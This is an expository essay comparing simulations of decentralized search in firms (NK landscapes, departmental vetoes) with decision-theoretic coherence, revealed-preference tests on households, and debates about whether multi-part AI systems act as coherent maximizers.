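# Local optima or incoherent preferences: what decentralized search in organizations shows about AI systems made of many parts

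## Decentralized search and coherent choice: the two ideas to be compared

In decentralized search, an organization looks for a good combination of choices while several of its parts each decide some of them. Management researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly by simulating firms on a computer. In decision theory, a chooser is coherent if it chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) over a stated set of outcomes. A composite system is a firm, a team of AI agents or anything else whose behaviour results from several parts that each decide something. Both ideas are relevant when such a system performs badly and an observer wants to know what kind of failure it is.

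*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes a mild example from earlier research on Toyota. When the company was developing a new Celica sports car, the styling department proposed a new front panel to make the car look more exciting. Manufacturing then had to rethink its tooling, and its suggestions changed the design again. The chief engineer and the general manager of manufacturing steered this exchange, which produced a design that was both new and easy to build.

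Now suppose nobody had steered it, and each department could put its own changes into effect. Styling alters the panel, manufacturing alters it back to save its tooling, and styling tries again. Someone who saw only the designs would see the firm keep switching between the old panel and the new one. The firm may have inconsistent preferences, so that no ranking of the designs could explain its choices. Or it may have a single aim, such as profit, but pursue it badly because nobody checks a change against that aim before adopting it. The designs alone do not show which is true. Making the question precise requires a model of how departments search and a definition of consistent preferences.

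### The NK model

The standard model of search in organizations comes from biology, where Stuart Kauffman used it to study how interactions among genes shape evolution. Levinthal (1997) applied it to firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. A firm in the model faces N yes/no decisions, such as whether to raise the advertising budget or widen the product range. A full set of answers is a joint policy, which can be written as a string of zeroes and ones. There are 2^N joint policies, so a firm with eight decisions has 256 to choose from.

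Each decision contributes something to performance, and its contribution depends on how the firm settles that decision and also on K of the others. Raising the advertising budget might contribute 0.8 when the firm sells a wide range and only 0.3 when it sells a narrow one. The computer fills in these values at random. For every combination of answers that matters to a decision it draws a number between 0 and 1, which makes 2^(K+1) draws per decision. The total, the score of a joint policy d for the whole firm, is the average of the contributions:

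V(d) = [c₁(d) + c₂(d) + … + c_N(d)] / N

Researchers picture the result as a landscape in which each joint policy is a location and its total is the height there. A searcher cannot see the whole landscape. It typically compares its current joint policy with one that differs in a single decision, switches if the new policy's total is higher, and repeats.

If K is 0, the searcher can find the best joint policy by settling decisions one at a time, because each decision has one better answer whatever the others are. As K grows, a change to one decision also alters the contributions of the decisions that depend on it, and the searcher starts to run into local optima, which are joint policies that no small change improves, though better ones exist further away. Levinthal found that when a landscape has several peaks, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which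 peak the firm finds.

In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) counted the peaks for firms with twelve decisions and 4,096 joint policies. A peak is any joint policy that beats all its one-step neighbours, so the count includes the best one. With interactions placed at random, they found an average of one peak at K = 0, 10.7 at K = 2, 87.9 at K = 6 and 315.1 at K = 11, where every decision affects every other. At K = 11, any change redraws all twelve contributions, so each joint policy's total is unrelated to those of its twelve neighbours. The chance that it is the highest of the thirteen is therefore 1/13, and 4,096 divided by 13 is about 315.

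Simple search finds the best joint policy less often as K rises. Rivkin and Siggelkow started a searcher that changes one decision at a time from every joint policy, and 29.4% of the starting points led to the best one at K = 2, against 12.0% at K = 4. They also found that K alone is a crude guide to the number of peaks. With the same number of interactions as at K = 2, a landscape had 3.4 peaks on average when a few core decisions influenced all the rest, and 129.0 when many independent decisions fed into a few sensitive ones. Published maps of real firms such as Vanguard, IKEA and Southwest Airlines show between 18 and 48 linked choices and a K of 2.2 to 3.5, so a moderate K is the realistic case, and even a moderate K can produce a great many peaks where search gets stuck.

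### Who decides, and by what score

So far there has been one searcher. To study organizations, modellers divide the decisions among managers. In their 2006 paper Rivkin and Siggelkow write the division as a string of letters: aaaabbbb gives the first four of eight decisions to department A and the other four to department B. In each period a manager looks at a few alternatives that differ from the present state in one of the department's own decisions, and scores them by the department's contributions alone. For department A that score is

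V_A(d) = [c₁(d) + c₂(d) + c₃(d) + c₄(d)] / 4

and department B has the matching score for decisions five to eight. The firm's total is the average of the two, so ranking joint policies by the total or by the sum of the departments' scores gives the same order.

What happens next depends on the firm's structure. In the decentralized version, each manager adopts the alternative that is best for the department, or keeps the current policy if none is better, and both departments start the next period from the new joint policy. In the hierarchical version, each manager sends two favourite options to a chief executive, who tries out the combinations and adopts the one with the highest total. An integrated firm, written aaaaaaaa, has one department that makes all eight decisions and judges them all by the total. Rivkin and Siggelkow started each kind of firm from the same random point, let it search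 for up to 200 periods, and expressed its total as a percentage of the best available. They repeated this on 1,000 new landscapes.

In a decentralized firm, managers can accept only changes that help their own departments and still leave both departments worse off. Suppose department A scores 0.50 and department B scores 0.60, so the firm's total, their average, is 0.55. Manager A finds a change that raises A to 0.58 but, because the departments interact, lowers B to 0.40. The total falls to 0.49, but manager A still makes the change because it is an improving move, meaning a change by one part that raises the score that part uses to judge changes. Manager B then finds an improving move that raises B from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowers A to 0.45. The total is now 0.50, and both departments score less than when they began. As Rivkin and Siggelkow specify in the 2007 paper, each manager evaluates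 a change on the assumption that the other department will stay as it is.

If A's manager had judged the first change by the total, the firm would have stayed at 0.55. The modeller chooses which score the managers use. In the 2006 set-up, managers always look at their own department, and the firm-wide view enters only through the chief executive or through integration. *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003), by the same two researchers, makes the choice a separate setting, in which an incentive system rewards subordinates for either departmental or firm-wide performance, whatever the hierarchy above them. A departmental reward depends only on a department's own score. The parts have a common objective when every manager tries to raise the same fixed score for joint policies.

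Incentives can also mix departmental and firm-wide rewards. Leitner (2021), in *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design*, simulated departments that allocate tasks among themselves under individualistic, balanced or altruistic pay schemes. The altruistic schemes did substantially better than the individualistic ones even when the tasks split cleanly into independent blocks, where one might expect selfish departments to do no harm. Blanco-Fernández (2026), in *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics*, reviews this work and reports that firm-wide incentives generally speed up improvement, because under departmental incentives managers block changes that would help the firm but leave the managers worse off. The size of the benefit depends on how the departments' decisions interact, but departmental incentives can keep a firm from settling too early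 on a mediocre policy.

Blanco-Fernández's own model also drops the assumption that the person at the top cares about the firm's total. Its chief executive maximizes personal pay over a horizon that the modeller can vary, while employees are paid according to their department's short-term results. Everyone has a clear aim, but nobody aims to maximize the firm's total. The firm performed best when the chief executive's horizon was as short as the employees', and worst when it was longest.

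Even when an organization's goals are fixed, the rule it uses to pursue them can make them seem to change. Albert and Csaszar (2026), in *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives*, simulated firms that care about both profit and social performance, each with its own NK landscape. One rule, which they call Combine, adopts a change if it raises the sum of the two. Another, Alternate, pursues one goal until no change improves it and then switches to the other. A firm can care about the two goals in the same way under either rule, but a firm that alternates will sometimes give up profit it has just gained, even though its goals haven't changed. Albert and Csaszar found that it often ended with at least as much profit as a firm that searched for profit alone, and with better social performance, because switching goals moved it off local optima.

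### What coherence requires

Decision theorists have an exact standard for consistent preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a chooser's preferences among options with uncertain results, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. The usual modern version has four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
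- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third option into both.
- Continuity: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that the chooser finds exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser meets these conditions if and only if one can assign every outcome a number u, its utility, such that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, an even gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the chooser prefers getting the middle outcome for certain. The conditions don't specify what the chooser should value or how good its results will be.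 A searcher that compares two neighbouring joint policies and always takes the one with the higher total can stop at a poor local optimum without having made any two choices that conflict.

Completeness is harder to satisfy than it sounds, as Albert and Csaszar's firms show. One project earns $100 million and produces two units of social good, and another earns $200 million and produces one unit. Neither is better on both counts, so they can't be ranked until somebody puts a dollar value on a unit of social good. At $50 million per unit, the second project is worth more, $250 million to $200 million. At $150 million per unit, the first is worth more, $400 million to $350 million. A firm that hasn't settled on a value may neither prefer one project nor be indifferent between them, in which case its preferences are incomplete.

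The simplest violation of transitivity is a preference cycle, in which a chooser picks B over A, C over B and A over C. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of somebody who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

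Such a person is open to a money pump, a series of offers, each accepted, that returns a chooser to the starting point with less money. Say the person holds an apple and $10, and would pay a little over $1 for any swap to a preferred fruit. A trader charges $1 a swap:

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | apple | $10 |
| 1 | apple and $1 | quince | $9 |
| 2 | quince and $1 | pear | $8 |
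| 3 | pear and $1 | apple | $7 |

The person wanted every swap, but after three of them has the same apple and $3 less. Two more rounds leave the person with the apple and $1. The trader only needs the person's preferences to stay the same while the offers repeat, and doesn't need hidden information or luck. Many arguments for the axioms similarly try to show that anyone who breaks a given condition will, in some sequence of offers, give up something of value for nothing.

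Some forecasters use the same reasoning to predict that capable AI systems will act as coherent maximizers, because incoherent ones lose things they value. AI Impacts concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength, and that it may change nothing in a system that cannot detect its own inconsistencies or alter its preferences. Its page illustrates the harm from inconsistency with a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, so that it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next.

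An AI system made of many parts, each deciding a piece of a task, has a good deal in common with that company, and management researchers have simulated these structures in firms for nearly three decades. The company with three chief executives is inconsistent because its aims change with the person in charge. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's decentralized firm, each manager applies a score that never changes, but the firm may still change its policy forever as the departments undermine each other's changes. It may also stop at a sticking point, a joint policy that it will not leave under its decision rules. Simulated firms have one large advantage over real ones as evidence on coherence, because the modeller knows every contribution and can compare each choice the firm made with every joint policy it could have had.

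## First step: fix what counts as a choice, and whose choice it is

An observer of a real firm or a team of AI agents sees much less than the modeller of a simulated one. The record usually shows which joint policies the system adopted, in what order, and perhaps what they cost. Whether it shows incoherence depends on what the observer takes the outcomes to be, whose preferences the observer is trying to infer, and which objective the observer judges the system by. Changing any of these can make the same record count as coherent instead of incoherent.

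### What counts as an outcome

The person who paid $3 to end up with the same apple looked incoherent because the money pump argument defines an outcome as only what the person holds, a fruit and some dollars. If an outcome is instead a whole history, meaning a complete record of everything that happened, the person may rank "swapped three times and paid $3" above "kept the apple and the money", which is odd but fits a single ranking.

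Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this into a general argument in 2018. Take any system and write down what it would do after every possible history. Then define a utility function that awards a point whenever the system does exactly that:

u(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Under this function, the system earns a point at every step and any other behaviour earns fewer, so the system maximizes it perfectly. The construction works for a robot that only twitches and for the carmaker that keeps switching between two front panels. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't rule this out, because most of them concern gambles, and an observer who watches one history sees no gambles. Only transitivity is left to test, and a history that happens once cannot violate it because it cannot be part of a cycle.

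Shah disputes the inference that capable AI systems will be goal-directed because they will be coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace describes goal-directed systems as ones that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Another critic, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarizes Shah as reasoning that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The critic thinks this is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

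Other replies object that Shah copied his utility function from the behaviour, and that nobody who worries about money pumps had such a function in mind. If we assume that the system needs some resource, such as money or energy, for other things and doesn't care how it spends that resource, then going round in circles is a waste. Training can have a similar effect, because a process that grades an AI system on later results will mark down strategies that run in circles. Shah accepts that coherence has content under assumptions like these, but he objects that the content comes from the assumptions, which no theorem supplies.

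The two sides disagree about how much this matters for forecasts, but both imply that an observer judging an organization has to fix the outcomes first, on grounds that don't depend on the behaviour in question. A clothes shop puts coats in its window every October and swimsuits every May, and nobody finds this incoherent, because displaying a coat in October and displaying one in May are different outcomes for anyone who sells clothes. The carmaker could defend its switching panels in the same way, but it would need a reason that an outsider could check, such as a change in what buyers like. A reason invented after the reversal, and that fits only this reversal, is as empty as Shah's function. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that expected utility theory doesn't prescribe anyone's ends and only rules out certain combinations of them. If the observer divides outcomes finely enough, the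 theory no longer rules out any combination.

A utility function can also be empty because it is too coarse. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent as a part of a system that responds rationally to some utility function, whatever the other parts do. They point out that this makes everything an agent with a constant utility function, because every action is a best action when all outcomes are worth the same. Since that description is consistent with any behavior, they define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the rest of the system. A manufacturing department that keeps its old tooling whatever styling does would not qualify.

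Their condition still admits a department that responds haphazardly, because haphazard responses also maximize a constant utility function. The observer therefore has to name a utility function that some responses would fail to maximize, and then watch how the department responds. Jørgensen and colleagues use these definitions to build a measure of how much a group acts as one agent.

### Who made the choice

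When a firm moves from joint policy a to joint policy b, it is tempting to write down "the firm prefers b to a". The step is valid only if the firm compared the two and could have stayed at a. Often it did neither:

- Two departments moved at once. Write 00 for the joint policy in which departments A and B both choose 0, and 10 for the one in which only A has switched to 1. A compares 00 with 10, B compares 00 with 01, and each likes what it sees. The firm lands on 11, which nobody compared with anything.
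- One department made the comparison, using its own score. In the earlier example of a decentralized firm, manager A's change lowered the firm's total from 0.55 to 0.49. That move reveals a preference of department A.
- The better alternative never came up. A firm that stays at a has not turned b down unless someone proposed b. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's hierarchical firm, for instance, the chief executive sees only combinations of the two options that each manager sends up.
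- A department compared b with a situation that no longer existed, because the other department had changed its choice in the meantime.
- The move was a trial. A firm that runs b for a month to see how it performs wants information, and when it goes back to a it has not changed its mind about anything.
- An outsider forced the move. A regulator banned a, or a supplier stopped making a part that a needs.

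Albert and Csaszar's distinction between choosing and searching explains why this list is so long. A decision-maker choosing among known alternatives can compare them all, while a searching firm has to discover its alternatives. Each option the firm adopts becomes the starting point for its next search and determines which alternatives it finds, so two firms with the same preferences may never face the same pair of options.

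A single chooser is also harder to find in an organization than in an individual person. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, a 2019 post on the blog Understanding Society, points out that an organization's departments form their beliefs separately and by different methods, and that its actions come from sub-agencies that disagree. An organization can therefore do both X and Y even though X undercuts Y. The post compares this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can guarantee consistent group choices from consistent voters, but it goes too far in suggesting that no organizational design can guarantee consistency either. Arrow's theorem excludes systems in which one voter decides everything, and the integrated firm is such a system because a single department judges every change by the total. Whether a given firm resembles the integrated firm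 has to be checked case by case.

### Whose objective

An NK model cannot show that a firm has a single objective, because the researcher builds one in by choosing an average to measure the firm's total performance. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's decentralized firm, no manager consults that total. A firm that ends up below the best total has fallen short by the researcher's measure, but not by its own unless somebody in the firm is trying to maximize it.

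Albert and Csaszar note that earlier NK studies, including those that scored divisions separately, still judged the firm by a single measure. Their model scores profit and social performance separately, each from 0 to 1, and they use it to compare five rules for deciding whether to move, including Combine and Alternate, which came up earlier. Of the other three, Maximize uses only profit. Penalize subtracts from profit any shortfall of social performance below a threshold. Satisfice is based on social performance when that is below the threshold and on profit otherwise.

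A small constructed example shows how much the rule matters. Joint policy P scores 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on social performance, while Q scores 0.6 and 0.5. The two policies differ in one decision, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | What it compares | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | profit: 0.7 for P, 0.6 for Q | settles on P |
| Combine | sum: 1.0 for P, 1.1 for Q | settles on Q |
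| Penalize | profit less shortfall: 0.5 for P, 0.6 for Q | settles on Q |
| Alternate | profit until stuck, then social performance until stuck | switches between P and Q without end |
| Satisfice | at P, social performance (0.3 against 0.5); at Q, profit (0.6 against 0.7) | switches between P and Q without end |

An observer would see the Satisfice firm choose Q over P, then P over Q, and no ranking of the two policies fits both choices. Yet the firm's aim, to clear the threshold and then earn as much as possible, consistently ranks Q above P. A manager who applied the whole aim would choose Q and stay there. The reversals come from the firm's rule, which at Q compares only profit, even though P misses the threshold.

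The simulations ran each setting 10,000 times, with firms searching over twelve decisions for 200 periods. Combine usually settled on a compromise, while Alternate typically kept moving. On average, Combine finished nearer to the ideal of high scores on both goals. Alternate's advantage over Maximize appears in a different measure. In every environment, more than half of the Alternate runs at some point reached a joint policy at least as good on both goals as the one Maximize reached. Much of that is automatic, because Alternate starts with profit half the time and then climbs to the same peak as Maximize. The measure also assumes that a firm can return to an earlier policy, which requires someone to have kept a record.

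Albert and Csaszar also cite a model by Ethiraj and Levinthal in which a firm changes policy only if no goal suffers. That firm would stay at whichever of P and Q it started with, so its choices don't rank the two policies.

### What a record of choices can show

Economists can test whether one chooser with fixed preferences could have produced a record of purchases, using only prices and quantities. If a household bought bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, x is directly revealed preferred to y. The relation extends through chains, so if x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x was not strictly cheaper than y when the household bought y.

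A constructed record of two weeks is enough to break it:

| Week | Price of food | Price of clothing | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 food, 1 clothing | $9 | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 food, 4 clothing | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 the household bought 4 food and 1 clothing when it could have bought 1 food and 4 clothing and kept $3, so it must prefer the first bundle. In week 2 it bought the second bundle when it could have bought the first and kept $3, so it must prefer the second.

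Afriat's theorem, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, makes the test exact. A finite record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that is continuous, increasing in every good and concave (so that extra units never add more than earlier ones) makes each purchase the best one within its budget. The theorem turns the search for that function into a search for numbers. Each purchase t gets a utility number u_t and a positive number λ_t, the worth of an extra dollar at the time, and every pair of purchases s and t must satisfy

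u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

For the record above, this requires u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3λ₁ − 3λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Some GARP violations are much larger than others, so economists also measure how serious they are. A common index, which goes back to Afriat, counts a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the household spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. A consistent record scores 1, and the one above scores 6/9, or about 0.67, as though the household had wasted up to a third of its money. *Consume Now or Later?* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) uses another measure, the smallest percentage changes to the recorded quantities that would let the household pass. By that measure the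 example needs an average change of about 16%, which is too large to attribute to recording errors.

The household's purchases in the example could be inconsistent because two different people made them. This would happen if one person always spends eight-ninths of the budget on food and shops in week 1, while the other always spends eight-ninths on clothing and shops in week 2. Each person has consistent preferences and makes the best purchase according to them.

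### Households as one chooser or several

*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) tested this explanation on real households, using a Russian survey that recorded purchases of 21 kinds of goods in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. It tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households. All 108 people living alone passed GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples failed. All 148 couples passed when the model treated each couple as two people with their own consistent preferences, who bargain and never settle on something when an alternative would be better for both.

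Because the single people all passed, Cherchye and colleagues assume that tastes stayed constant and interpret the 31 failures as shifts in bargaining power. Small shifts can account for most of them. If the members split the budget equally in every round, the model is equivalent to a single chooser and 31 couples fail. If one member receives 50.5% and the other 49.5%, and the larger share can go to a different member in each round, 19 fail. At 55% and 45% one couple fails, and at 60% and 40% none does.

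To interpret these pass rates, we need to know how often a household would pass by chance. Cherchye and colleagues simulated households that spent the same budgets at random. On average, only 12.6% of them failed GARP, and 2.2% failed the 60/40 bargaining model. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a couple acts as one chooser, and even weaker evidence that it bargains. Failures are more informative, and real couples failed GARP more often (21%) than the random shoppers did. Errors in the data could account for some of this, since the survey recorded one week of consumption per round and the researchers averaged prices by region.

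Adams and colleagues applied a more demanding test to 2,083 married couples in Spain, using their purchases in eight categories of goods over four consecutive quarters. The test also requires the single chooser to discount the future at a constant rate. That rate fixes all the λs in Afriat's inequalities, which makes the test much harder to pass. Only 14% of couples passed, compared with about 15% of randomly simulated purchases, so the model did no better than chance. When each member could have their own constant discount rate, 97.2% of couples passed, against about 41% of random purchases.

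| Study | Model | Couples | Passed | Random purchases that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherchye and colleagues | one chooser | 148 | 79% | 87% |
| Cherchye and colleagues | two members, 60/40 split | 148 | 100% | 98% |
| Adams and colleagues | one chooser, constant discounting | 2,083 | 14% | 15% |
| Adams and colleagues | two members, each with constant discounting | 2,083 | 97% | 41% |

The gap between 97% and 41% is the best evidence here for the model with several choosers, but the comparison is biased in that model's favor. Adams and colleagues let real couples use any difference in discount rates within the range searched, but for couples who passed, they let the random purchases use only as large a difference as the real couple had needed. They also assume that couples foresee the future perfectly and can borrow freely. People living alone, whose choices can't result from bargaining,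 did fit constant discounting better than couples did. Among 189 of them, the pass rate was 14 percentage points higher than the rate for random purchases.

Cherchye and colleagues pointed to changes in bargaining power to explain why couples look inconsistent, whereas the Spanish study points to differences in patience. In its data, a model with fixed power and unequal patience fitted much better than one with changing power and equal patience. A household's purchases can show that no single fixed chooser made them, but inferring what went on between the members takes further assumptions.

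The same holds for a firm or a team of AI agents, and the test carries over to any chooser that faces prices, including a language model. For yes/no decisions without prices, a list of the available options can do the same job: whatever the system picked is revealed preferred to everything else on the list. If nobody kept the list, there is nothing to test. An observer who wants to tell incoherence from poor search should therefore record, for every move:

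- The starting point. A system that looks only one change ahead has compared its current joint policy with that policy's neighbours and nothing else. Two systems with identical aims that start in different places can settle on different policies without disagreeing about either.
- The order of moves. This includes whether the parts moved in turn or at once, and which joint policy each was responding to. Without it, an observer cannot distinguish a system that chose 11 over 10 from one that landed on 11 because both parts moved together.
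- Who could veto. If one part can block a change, then staying put shows only that somebody objected, and the observer needs to know who.
- What each part knew. This means the options it considered, the scores it could see, and whether its information about the other parts was up to date when it chose.

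## When the system is stuck: has it missed something better, or refused it?

When a firm adopts a joint policy and stops changing, an observer has little evidence of why it stopped. Rivkin and Siggelkow argue in their 2006 paper that such sticking points have two origins. Managers with limited time and knowledge may not know of any alternative they would prefer. Or they may know of other alternatives, but none that everyone who has to consent would accept.

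A firm that is stuck because it missed something better can still have consistent preferences. Its managers can rank every joint policy the same way and never come across the one they rank highest. The firm does badly by its own objective because it searched badly. A refusal to move is harder to fit to a single ranking. Suppose the sales department blocks a move from a to b, and production would have blocked the move from b to a if the firm had started at b. The firm then prefers neither policy. It isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent chooser would switch for a small reward. This looks much more like incomplete preferences.

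### Case 1: the same totals with two explanations

A small constructed firm shows how alike the two can look. Departments A and B each make one yes/no decision:

| Joint policy | Total | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 01 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 11 | 18 | 16 | 2 |

In the first case, both departments care only about the total, so the last two columns don't matter. The departments consider one change at a time, starting from 00. If A alone switched, the total would fall from 12 to 8, and if B alone switched, it would fall to 6, so neither does. The firm stays at 00, a local optimum, although 11 would give it 18.

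Nothing in this record is incoherent. The firm chose 00 over both 10 and 01, and both choices fit the ranking 11, 00, 10, 01. It has never chosen between 00 and 11, because neither department can reach 11 alone. If a consultant proposes a package move, in which both departments switch at once, the departments compare 18 with 12 and accept. Where the firm ends up depends more on luck than on its preferences. A firm with the same aims that started at 10 would go to 00 if A moved first and to 11 if B moved first.

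Now keep the totals, but let each department care only about its own score, and give each a veto over every change, including changes to the other's decision. At 00 the firm looks just as it did before. A would lose a point by switching alone, and so would B. This time, though, the consultant's proposal fails:

| The firm is at | The offer | Common objective | Separate scores with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
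| 00 | 11 | accepts, 18 against 12 | B refuses, 2 against 6 |
| 11 | 00 | refuses, 12 against 18 | A refuses, 6 against 16 |

The firm with vetoes keeps whichever of the two policies it has, even if the other improves slightly. If 11 improved for both departments, to 17 for A and 3 for B, B would still refuse to leave 00, so the firm cannot have been indifferent between the two policies.

The vetoes have to cover the other department's decision. Without them, B would leave 11 by switching back to 0, which raises B's score from 2 to 3 and cuts A's from 16 to 5. A would then switch back too, raising its score from 5 to 6, and the firm would end up at 00.

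The two versions also differ in whether the stuck firm is wasting anything. Under the common objective, 00 is dominated because both departments would be better off at 11. With separate scores and vetoes, neither 00 nor 11 is dominated. The total is six points lower at 00, but nobody in that firm is trying to raise it.

### The direct offer as a test

An observer can therefore separate the two explanations by offering the firm the distant option directly. Where possible, the observer should test the switch in both directions, since a firm that refuses to move from 00 to 11 may simply rank 00 higher. If it also refuses to move from 11 to 00, no strict ranking of the two policies can explain both refusals.

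A firm may also refuse to move in either direction for another reason. Suppose the departments share the common objective, but changing both decisions loses the firm the equivalent of 7 points. Moving from 00 to 11 gains only 6, so the firm sensibly stays at 00, and it would also stay at 11 if it started there. The observer can check for this by changing who benefits. If A's score at 11 is raised by 5 points, the total there rises to 23. The firm with a common objective now gains 11 points, more than the 7 it loses by switching, so it moves. The firm with vetoes still refuses, because B would still get only 2. If B's score is raised by 5 points instead, both firms move.

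The offer also has to come with a believable score. A department may turn down an excellent policy because it doubts the forecast, and such a refusal is not evidence about its preferences. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (2026) simulates teams that develop products by testing prototypes. In its main example, the best of 16,384 possible prototypes scores 0.763, and the average is 0.670. The error in a single test is about 0.09, which is about twice the spread of scores across all prototypes and as large as the gap between the best prototype and an average one. With errors that large, a manager who saw one disappointing trial of 11 could reasonably go on preferring 00.

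Competitors sometimes unintentionally show a firm a better policy. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) simulates 100 firms that search the same NK landscape from different starting points. Each firm improves one decision at a time, and when no neighbouring joint policy is better, it may learn from others in the industry. This resembles a direct offer, because a firm whose own search has ended can still reach a distant policy. But each firm has only one measure of performance, so no department can object that a policy that is good for the firm is bad for the department. Real firms that fail to copy a successful rival might have missed the better policy or refused it.

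A chief executive can make the offer too, and can also take the veto away. If Case 1 took place in Rivkin and Siggelkow's hierarchical firm, where each manager sends up two favourites, the chief executive would see all four joint policies and choose 11. B's score would drop from 6 to 2, and B couldn't block the change. If each manager could send only one favourite, both would send 0. The firm would then seem to the chief executive to have no better option, because the managers had filtered out 11.

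A firm that refuses one package might still accept another. A firm with dozens of decisions may turn down the joint policy with the highest total while being unaware of another that would suit all its departments. The observer needs to offer a policy of that kind too before concluding that further search would not help.

### A committee that keeps what it has

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2019 that a committee with vetoes is often a better model of a system than a single chooser with a utility function. His example is a pizza eater with two internal members. One prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni whatever else is on the pizza, the other feels the same way about mushrooms, and both must agree to any swap. They won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, but they will trade either for a pizza with both toppings.

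A trader can't take money from such a committee through a series of swaps that returns it to its first pizza. Every member must agree to every swap, so no member's score ever falls. But having the same pizza and less money would lower the score of any member who cares about money. The same reasoning protects the stuck firm in Case 1 from this kind of money pump, although philosophers dispute whether cleverer ones work against incomplete preferences.

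Wentworth also argued the converse, that for any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options, one can construct a committee with vetoes that has exactly those preferences. Sometimes one member is enough, in which case the preferences are complete and a single utility function describes them. Case 1 with vetoes needs two members, because the firm prefers 00 to both 10 and 01 but has no preference between any other pair, and no single score could reproduce that. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a related theorem for gambles. If a chooser meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that the chooser likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first gamble at least as high an expected utility as the second.

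This fits a stuck firm only if its departments can block changes that affect them. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where each trader can refuse a trade and cares only about their own holdings. Departments are different, because A's decision changes B's score whether or not B agrees. So Rivkin and Siggelkow's decentralized firm, where each department changes its own decisions freely, isn't a committee in Wentworth's sense. A firm comes closer to one if changes need sign-off from every department they affect.

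A veto by itself also doesn't make preferences incomplete. If both departments in Case 1 care about the total, each can hold a veto and the firm will still accept 11. The two refusals occur only when there are both vetoes and conflicting scores. One of Wentworth's readers made much the same point, saying that the result came mostly from requiring unanimity and very little from the internal members. Wentworth largely agreed.

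The model also leaves open what the committee does when it has no current option to keep. If a regulator bans the firm's present policy and the firm must pick either 00 or 11, A wants one and B the other, so their preferences don't settle the choice. Whichever they pick, perhaps because A's manager has been there longer, will then look permanent. Founding conditions also had lasting effects on Levinthal's simulated firms, but a committee with vetoes would show such effects even if it knew about every peak. The influence of history on a firm therefore doesn't show whether the firm missed something better or refused it.

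Wentworth has since changed his mind about how stable these committees are, because members could make binding deals that compensate whoever loses from a change. A stuck firm whose departments can't make such deals still fits his original model.

### How often search alone gets stuck

A system can easily miss something better, at least in simulations. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) give fuller counts of peaks for firms with twelve decisions. They call the pattern with a few core decisions "centralized" and the pattern with a few sensitive decisions "dependent".

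| | Centralized | Random | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of peaks, K = 1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 55.4 |
| K = 2 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 129.0 |
| K = 4 | 10.9 | 39.7 | 206.0 |
| K = 6 | 32.2 | 87.9 | 248.0 |
| Starting points that lead to the best policy, K = 2 | 56.4% | 29.4% | 3.3% |
| K = 4 | 25.3% | 12.0% | 1.5% |

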